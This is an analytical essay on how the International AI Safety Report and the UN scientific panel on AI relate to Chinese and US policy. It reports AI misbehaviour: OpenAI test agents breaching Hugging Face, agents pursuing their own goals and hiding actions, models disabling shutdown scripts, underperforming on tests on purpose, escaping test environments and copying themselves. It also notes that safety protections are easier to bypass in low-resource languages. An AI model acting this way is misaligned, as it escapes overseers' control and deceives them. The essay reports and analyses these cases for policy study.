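The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, after three days of in-person meetings and more than 60 online meetings. The members' conclusions on safety were close to those of the second report. They found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) already violate instructions in some cases.

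They covered a much wider range of subjects, including some that Bengio's writers had dropped from the second report, such as privacy and market concentration. They found, for instance, that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15 per cent. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13.

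Some passages could be awkward for Beijing. The members wrote that AI lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations, and cited a study of 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably. Neither passage names a country. The members credited the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek with giving open-source AI a "powerful impetus", but warned that developers can do almost nothing to prevent misuse once they release a model openly.

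A panel with two Chinese members can write about surveillance, at least in general terms. This weakens the idea that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on an assessment only if it keeps to catastrophic risks. But Song and Wang may not have agreed with the passages on surveillance, because the report represents a "broad consensus" and, under its disclaimer, no member has to endorse every point.

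Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, thought the panel had given up too much to stay neutral. He objected that it defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it, and predicted that governments would copy the omission into their policies. He acknowledges that the members wrote elsewhere that decisions about design and deployment are the main drivers of harm. His criticism is therefore fair to the definition but less fair to the report as a whole.

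The report credits all 40 members jointly, not by section, so Song's and Wang's individual contributions are unknown. Zeng is not a member, but his influence is slightly easier to see. The panel used an index that he and his colleagues compiled as its source for the finding that some AI governance instruments have no way to measure whether they work.

Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund paid for the panel's work or supported it in kind. The report does not list China's government among the donors.

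### Briefs on loss of control and on capacity

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The first brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was about this breach. The panel published it on 21 September, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), sets out the conclusions.

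The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel's members were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they are doing. If so, safeguards that work today may fail once agents understand them well enough to plan around them. The panel concluded that stopping this breach did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not consider the uncertainty reassuring.

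Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system instead of a laboratory. The second report had used almost the same three-part division in February, when it found that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. The two findings are compatible, since the breach ended and people remained in charge. But the brief gave governments a real case to examine using this division, which had rested largely on experiments and theory.

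The case was American, which matters for Chinese participation because OpenAI and Hugging Face presumably held most of the evidence, and a scientist in Hangzhou could hardly rerun the test. The release quotes Bengio and Qinghua Lu, the Australian member, but not Song or Wang. They may still have taken part, since quotations in a press release are poor evidence of who did the work.

The November brief covered what a country needs to benefit from AI. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), countries can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build their own, and the choice should depend on the problem, the resources and national priorities. The panel thought that investment in data was the scarcest and had the highest reuse value. It also found that countries could adapt language models at modest cost by using open models, rented computing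 power and carefully chosen local data. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* cautions that in some languages with little digital text, users can get round a model's safety protections more easily. A government that adapts an open model would therefore have to test it in its own languages.

These conclusions suit China well. Its delegate had asked for work on capacity in February, and Chinese companies supply many of the leading open models. In July the panel had also named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as subjects for future briefs, but not capacity. Still, the evidence doesn't show that China influenced the panel's choice of subject. More than 1,500 written submissions preceded the Geneva meeting, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first,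 so the panel could have chosen the subject to please governments in general.

### Scientific independence or government ownership

In 2025, negotiators disagreed about how much say governments should have in the panel's work. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries at the UN, gives an insider's account of the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more influence over nominations. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. China speaks alongside the developing countries at the UN, but Oweke doesn't distinguish its position from theirs.

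Oweke sees the same conflict between credibility and legitimacy that Clark and colleagues found in environmental assessments. He also doubts whether the panel can stay independent of technology companies, because four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones.

Oxford researchers Morse, Trager and Lall had already proposed a compromise in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the annual report, and a council of 40 governments would approve it. Any government on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but it would need a two-thirds majority to change the text.

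If China had a seat on this council and wanted to change a sentence about surveillance, it would need 27 of the 40 votes. It would have to persuade 26 other governments, and any 14 could block the change. If it failed, it could record its objection in a footnote, but the sentence would stay. The IPCC requires consensus for approval, so a single determined government can hold up the wording. In the Report, Bengio can keep a sentence no matter how many governments object.

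Under this design, 27 governments could vote down a sound finding. Morse and colleagues thought the risk worth taking because governments would be more likely to use a text they had approved. As a safeguard, separate working groups would publish their own reports twice a year. The council could not amend these reports, so the evidence would stay in print even if the council cut it from the annual report.

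They also wanted the expert committee to exclude anyone currently employed by a government or company. This rule could have excluded many of China's best-known AI scientists, depending on how the UN treated state academies and laboratories.

The General Assembly adopted neither the council nor the two-thirds vote. The panel's members control the text, and the UN secretariat does not review or approve their findings. Governments appoint the members and may decide in 2027 whether the panel should continue. This arrangement has a clear advantage for two rivals, because neither China nor the United States can block a finding, though neither has accepted one.

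The resolution also left out rules of procedure because, according to Oweke, governments could not agree on them. On the day of the vote, the British delegate asked the panel's members to decide how to handle differences of opinion and to publish the result. In their July report, the members described their meetings and broad consensus but no procedure for dissent, so Song and Wang had no published right to a footnote if either objected to the passage on surveillance. Britain's 2024 rules for the Report at least let a nominee put a disagreement on record.

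### Complement or competitor

The UN describes its panel as complementary to other assessments, and so far that is mostly true. The Report is longer, more technical and limited to risks at the frontier, while the panel also covers benefits, rights and development, and can publish a brief within months of an incident. The panel's members also relied heavily on the second report, citing it for the "evidence dilemma" and for their view that assuring safety largely depends on developers' goodwill.

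Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed meeting in July at which participants saw the two reports as converging on the same risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and disruption to jobs. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bengio leads both bodies and one cites the other. It is no more independent than the agreement between the Soviet and American models of nuclear winter, which shared their data. Governments would learn more from a finding that the UN panel reached from separate evidence, or from a reasoned disagreement with the Report.

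The two reports compete for Bengio's time and for the attention of ministers, few of whom will read two assessments a year. Beijing has some reason to prefer the UN panel, because the General Assembly appointed it, no British agency runs its secretariat, and it treats development as part of its subject. Washington probably prefers the International AI Safety Report, although it withheld its backing from the second edition too. Morse and colleagues suggested giving Britain's AI Security Institute a role in the UN panel's work on risks, so that the two reports could eventually merge. A merger would save effort, but a government that rejected the combined report would have no second one to turn to.

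China is also planning a third series, of annual reports on frontier AI safety and governance. Zeng chaired a symposium on the series in Beijing on 20 March 2026. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation with its headquarters in Beijing, intends to publish the reports. Its founders include Alibaba, Tencent, China's national cybersecurity response centre and the laboratory that Wang now directs. The writers planned to examine where countries agree and disagree about the risks, and how they might coordinate their policies. The first findings were due at the organisation's 2026 summit in Wuzhen.

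These reports could fill a gap in the Report's evidence. No Chinese company reviewed the second International AI Safety Report, but Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and the model developer MiniMax took part in the symposium. If such companies described their own safety tests in the new series, Bengio's writers could cite them. Foreign participants in the symposium included the OECD, UNESCO and Zeng's Cambridge co-leader, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. But because of who founded the body, it will find it hard to persuade readers abroad that it would publish a finding that embarrassed the Chinese government. Its reports will be most useful where they contain test results that outsiders can check.

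The Report's future is less settled than the UN panel's. On 20 February 2026, at a session on the second report, Bengio pledged continued support for independent assessments of this kind, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). It is unclear from this pledge whether he would chair a third edition, or whether China would again name somebody to the Report's advisory panel. Britain's promise to keep providing the secretariat for now suggests that the participating countries expected the work to continue. The UN panel's next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

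## What the assessment has changed in Beijing and Washington

Rival governments can come closer on AI risk by using the same words for a danger, agreeing on how likely and serious it is, giving it the same priority, or acting on it together. By late 2026, leaders in Beijing and Washington both spoke of keeping AI under human control, and they had agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. There is little public evidence that the Report caused this, or that the two governments rank the dangers the same way.

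### Who read the second report

Experts in Washington discussed the second report within days of its publication, although the US government had declined to back it. At a CSIS seminar on 10 February 2026, Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the report, said that governments had wanted a shared evidence base because there was little consensus even on the technical facts about AI. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026) described the seminar as one of the first in-depth public examinations of the report. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, also summarised the findings in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Neither the seminar nor the blog post shows that anyone in the Trump administration used the report.

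Xu was writing for China Daily, an English-language state newspaper, so the article mainly shows what a Beijing paper wanted foreigners to notice. Xu highlighted China's 24.2 per cent share of the notable AI models of 2024, the report's account of China's safety framework, and voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. But Xu also quoted the warning that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, a warning that applies to most of the leading Chinese models.

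Liu and Yuan, two research assistants at a governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, published a Chinese-language commentary on WeChat. In their English notice, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026), they ask whether the world has become safer since the first report. This is a modest reception for a document with a Chinese government nominee on its panel. The report may have received more attention than this, since ministries seldom publish what they read, and if Yi Zeng briefed officials in private, there would be no public record of it.

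Chinese officials and state media have shown more open interest in the UN panel. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, affirmed China's support for it in September 2025, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. A day earlier, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, quoted Bengio's view that science can't guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. *When AI Crosses the Line, How Can Countries Hold the Boundary Together?* (2026), from a local broadcaster in the city of Qingzhou, covered the panel's September brief.

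### Similar words for losing control

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is the closest thing it has to an official list of advanced AI risks. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, has issued a new version every September since 2024. According to Asia Society's mid-2026 analysis, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, version 2.0, issued in 2025, covered loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also introduced a system for grading risks. The second International AI Safety Report described version 2.0 five months later, so at least in this case, information passed from Beijing to the Report.

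The next version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), lists preventing loss of control among its five guiding principles. The committee warns that a model may break rules to finish a task, acquire permissions and resources that nobody gave it, deceive the people testing it, or refuse a user's instructions. A box gives examples of models that disabled a script meant to shut them down, deliberately did badly on tests, or escaped from a test environment and broke into real systems. In the preface, the committee adds that AI has begun to improve itself and that people should watch whether its development goes beyond what they can foresee and control.

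Readers of the second report would recognise most of this, but the two texts have different uses. The second report divides loss of control into ability, tendency and opportunity, which helps an official judge how close the danger is. TC260 lists kinds of bad behaviour and pairs risks with safeguards, which is more useful to a company deciding what to test.

Beijing and Washington can also mean different things by "AI safety". The Chinese term *anquan* means both safety and security, and TC260 counts export controls among the *anquan* risks of AI because they can cut off supplies of chips, software and services. Washington defends its export controls as a security measure. If the two governments signed an agreement to reduce AI safety risks, Chinese officials could reasonably say that it covered American chip policy, which would surprise American officials.

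Chinese and American leaders now sound alike in their general statements about AI. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The translation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo in which MIRI, an American campaign group, collected such statements to show that Beijing is willing to coordinate. In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of AI. His administration prefers to call the technology "superintelligence", whereas the Report covers general-purpose AI.

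### Estimates and priorities

In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank under the industry ministry and a member of CnAISDA, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. *AI Safety in China* explains that CAICT considers how severe a harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. CAICT gave data leaks from company chatbots medium priority because the harm is fairly limited but the leaks are likely and the technology is mature. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence would be extremely severe, but CAICT thought it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

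CAICT's assessment of loss of control is close to the Report's, since the second report also found that AI systems still lacked the necessary abilities. But CAICT then ranked the risk against others, which the Report's rules forbid its writers to do. Under CAICT's method, the ranking can change quickly. Once an AI system does in the real world what researchers had seen only in experiments, the estimates of likelihood and maturity both rise, and loss of control moves up the list even if nobody considers it more severe.

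A year later the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published a much more alarming account. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), an author signing as Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The author added that during an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself, it might develop unexpected goals and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website republished the passage as a separate article on 27 November.

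Unlike the second report, the essay mentions no disagreement among experts about this danger. Qing Yuan also gives no probability, date or study, so the passage shows that the Party's journal will print the warning, but not how likely the leadership thinks the danger is. For the same reason, the essay doesn't prove that Chinese and Western estimates have converged.

The essay's recommendations are much milder than its warning. Qing Yuan wants laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI under human control, but advises starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, because the great powers trust each other so little. The essay lists joint risk assessment among the kinds of cooperation that mistrust has held up. It doesn't mention the Report or the UN panel there, though an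 author who considered either a successful joint assessment would have had an obvious reason to.

In Framework 3.0, TC260 also describes promoting innovation as the primary task, although it calls for research on common rules for catastrophic AI risks. CAICT found that Chinese safety tests mainly check whether a model complies with Chinese laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks.

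The American priority is cybersecurity. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to Asia Society's analysis, developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The order is not aimed at broader social harms such as bias. According to the same analysis, which does not mention the Report, the White House's cyber office played a major part in drafting the order, with help from security agencies.

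If the two governments share a practical priority, it is AI-assisted hacking. CAICT tested 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and found that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. It rated two of the models high-risk. But hacking is especially awkward for the two governments to discuss, because each suspects the other of doing it. Asia Society points to recent revelations about Chinese operations against American infrastructure.

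Loss of control has a firmer place among researchers' priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the July update of the list first agreed in 2025, has a section on assessing that risk and another on secure testing facilities, though governments don't have to fund either.

### Where the similar views came from

Chinese warnings about uncontrolled AI predate the Report. In July 2023, four months before Bletchley, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that the technology must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. At the same briefing, Zeng said that AI might one day cause human extinction. He had signed two public statements on the dangers of advanced AI that spring. MIRI's memo collects these statements. Beijing can't have learned this language from the Report, though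 the Report may have helped keep it in use.

Chinese researchers have also produced their own evidence. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested 21 language models in situations where an agent might copy itself without permission, for instance because someone had reduced its computing resources. *AI Safety in China* reported that more than half showed a tendency to do so. On 25 July 2026 Zeng told a meeting in Beijing that his team had catalogued 176 patterns of harmful human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in current models. He concluded that many risks had yet to appear, which is debatable because some of the patterns may never appear. As described in *AI Safety Risks Become Prominent* (Zhao, Liu and Kong, 2026), he based his argument on his own research, not on the Report he advises.

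The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a third possible cause. On 24 July *Qiushi*'s website published *Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026), in which an author signing as Zhong Yan treated the breach as a long-held fear come true. On whether AI might escape control, Zhong Yan cites Geoffrey Hinton (who put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent), Elon Musk and Yann LeCun (who considers the fear exaggerated), but not the Report. In Framework 3.0, TC260 attributes its examples of misbehaving models to "industry reports".

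Chinese concern about agents predated the breach, however. On 19 July, experts at the Shanghai conference held a forum with a session on agents getting out of control, according to Sina Tech's *AI Safety Governance Results Released Together in Shanghai* (2026). They must have planned it before the breach. The breach probably gave officials and Party writers a vivid example of something specialists had already been telling them about.

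Several kinds of evidence would help to separate these causes:

- **Borrowed ideas.** Many people write about loss of control, but the Report has some concepts of its own, such as the "evidence dilemma" and the three-part division of loss of control. If a Chinese or American policy document used one of these, the Report would be a likely source. The match has to be close, though. Xinhua's story on the UN panel repeats the point that by the time evidence about AI is clear it may be too late to act. This resembles the evidence dilemma, but Xinhua credits it to the panel and does not mention the Report.
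- **Borrowed mistakes.** The second report gets the size of DeepSeek-V3 wrong. An official text with the same error would be hard to explain in any other way.
- **What changes between versions.** Framework 3.0 gives agents and robots their own risk categories. In CCTV's *AI Safety Governance Upgraded Again* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng told state television that the new attention to agents followed a leap in AI's abilities since late 2025. The second report has no section on robots, so that addition probably reflects developments in industry.
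- **Accounts from the people who drafted the documents.** Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026) names two bodies that worked on the text under the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Their staff could say whether they had the Report on their desks, and so could American officials who worked on the June order.

A future edition of the Report could offer a better test of its influence. The case for influence would be strong if that edition identified a new danger that no Chinese laboratory had studied and no accident had revealed, and TC260 then added the danger to the next framework and cited the Report.

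On present evidence, any similarities between the Report and Chinese policy seem to come from the Chinese scientists, who formed their views through their own research and contact with foreign colleagues, and then advised both Bengio and their own government. The Report's influence in Washington is even harder to find, since the administration declined to back it and focused its main order on hacking.

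### The official talks

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and White House staff led the delegations, and the talks lacked technical expertise. In Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 Asia Society still called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

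Xi and Trump revived the idea at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. Beijing announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result, while Washington at first issued no statement. In September the two countries' trade delegations discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). AI came up again during Xi's three-day visit to the White House that month, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) cover in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. The two presidents agreed there to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

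Bessent announced on 10 November that the presidents would take the dialogue further in Shenzhen the following week. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that there was still no public statement explaining who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

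No public statement by the negotiators credits the Report or the UN panel, and Asia Society's long review of the agencies and experts involved mentions neither. Any connection is more likely to be through people. China's foreign ministry depends on outside experts, including Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua. Asia Society considers three of the Report's advisers, Zeng, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, among the most likely sources of technical advice for a government channel, and would see Zeng's presence on the Chinese team as a sign of how Beijing intends to approach the talks. This is a prediction by outsiders, and none of the three has authority to negotiate.

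The American side has no comparable link. Bessent leads it because the dialogue grew out of the trade talks, and the Treasury has little experience with AI. The government's main testers of advanced models work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. According to Asia Society, American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with Chinese AI safety researchers. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which supplied the American nominees to the Report's panel, so CAISI could have been the natural choice to bring the Report's findings into the talks.

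A shared assessment could help with the alert channel. A Chinese company's agent could escape from a test and spend a night inside a foreign firm's servers without damaging anything. TC260's 2025 guidelines for AI emergencies grade incidents by the importance of the services or data affected, the business losses and the harm to society. This incident might rank near the bottom, and officials in Beijing would not feel obliged to alert Washington.

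The answer would be different under the Report's three-part division, because the agent had the ability to escape, acted on a goal that its developers did not intend, and was in a setting that let it succeed. Officials in both capitals would want to know about that, even with no damage done. If the negotiators adopted the division as a trigger for alerts, the Report would have contributed directly to joint action. They have shown no public sign of considering it.

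### The case for assessment

The Report's use of public evidence is the best argument that it can lead to common understanding. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it, and in Washington this can sound like a request for sensitive American technology. The Report avoids this problem because it reviews published research.

The assessment also continued while the two governments held no dialogue on AI, between the end of the Geneva channel and the Beijing summit. In that period, Bengio and his colleagues published two full reports and two updates with Chinese participation. When officials began to talk again, they could have started from a current summary of the evidence, which scientists from both countries had worked on.

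A third argument is that participation raises scientists' standing in China. This is plausible but hard to show, because Zeng already sat on a national committee and Yao already had a Turing Award. The effect may be greater for younger people. Kwan Yee Ng was a senior programme manager when she wrote for the first report. By the end of 2025 she was Concordia AI's head of international governance, and journalists from *Nature* were consulting her on China's role. But this suggests standing abroad rather than in China, and it may be due to her other work.

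### Objections and replies

The Report's writers can't see the most important test results, and this problem is growing. The June order makes the American measure of dangerous cyber abilities secret, and officials reportedly told CAISI that month to stop publishing its evaluations while the order took effect. Even American companies struggle to share access. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to test each other's public models.

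A good deal of evidence still becomes public. OpenAI disclosed the July breach, and CAICT published its results for all 15 coding models. Writers can compare such evidence without asking either government for secrets. But this depends on companies and agencies continuing to publish, and the Report cannot make them do so.

The Chinese participants don't represent Chinese opinion. Zeng, Yao and Zhang had signed warnings about advanced AI before they joined, but CAICT gave loss of control a fairly low priority. A Western official would have been wrong in 2025 to assume that Beijing shared the participants' views.

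This objection was weaker by late 2026, because the Party's own journal was publishing warnings at least as strong as the Chinese advisers'. Bengio's rules also require the writers to describe disagreements among experts, so the Report doesn't have to adopt its advisers' opinions. It would still benefit from a Chinese adviser who doubts that loss of control is a serious danger, if only because the writers could then present the sceptical case as Chinese researchers make it.

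The text is not binding. Experts from AI100, a long-running Stanford University study of AI, made a similar complaint about the summits in November 2026. According to Kommersant's *Five-Year Cycle of AI Safety Talks Has Brought No Progress* (2026), they wrote that the declarations have neither legal force nor any effect as norms, and criticised the United States and China for treating AI as a contest they must win.

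A nonbinding text can still matter, however. China's safety framework is also voluntary, but Wen Yuheng argued that regulators can use it to assess companies, and that companies that follow it may win customers' trust. Such a document gains force when an authority decides to use it. Neither Beijing nor Washington has publicly adopted the Report in this way, so the critics are right on this point for now, though that may change.

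**China may be taking part for prestige.** Xu's article in China Daily presents the second report partly as recognition of Chinese achievements. Zhong Yan used the July breach to argue that American policy neglects safety. A government could take credit for helping with an assessment and use the evidence against its rival without changing anything at home.

Governments often join international projects for prestige, and that motive can be useful. A state that wants credit for the Report has something to lose if it leaves or openly dismisses an unwelcome finding. Both motives can also exist together, as when Xu praised China's framework and quoted the warning about open-weight models in the same article. A better test would be whether Chinese officials and newspapers still cited the Report after a finding that embarrassed Beijing, such as a poor result for a named Chinese model.
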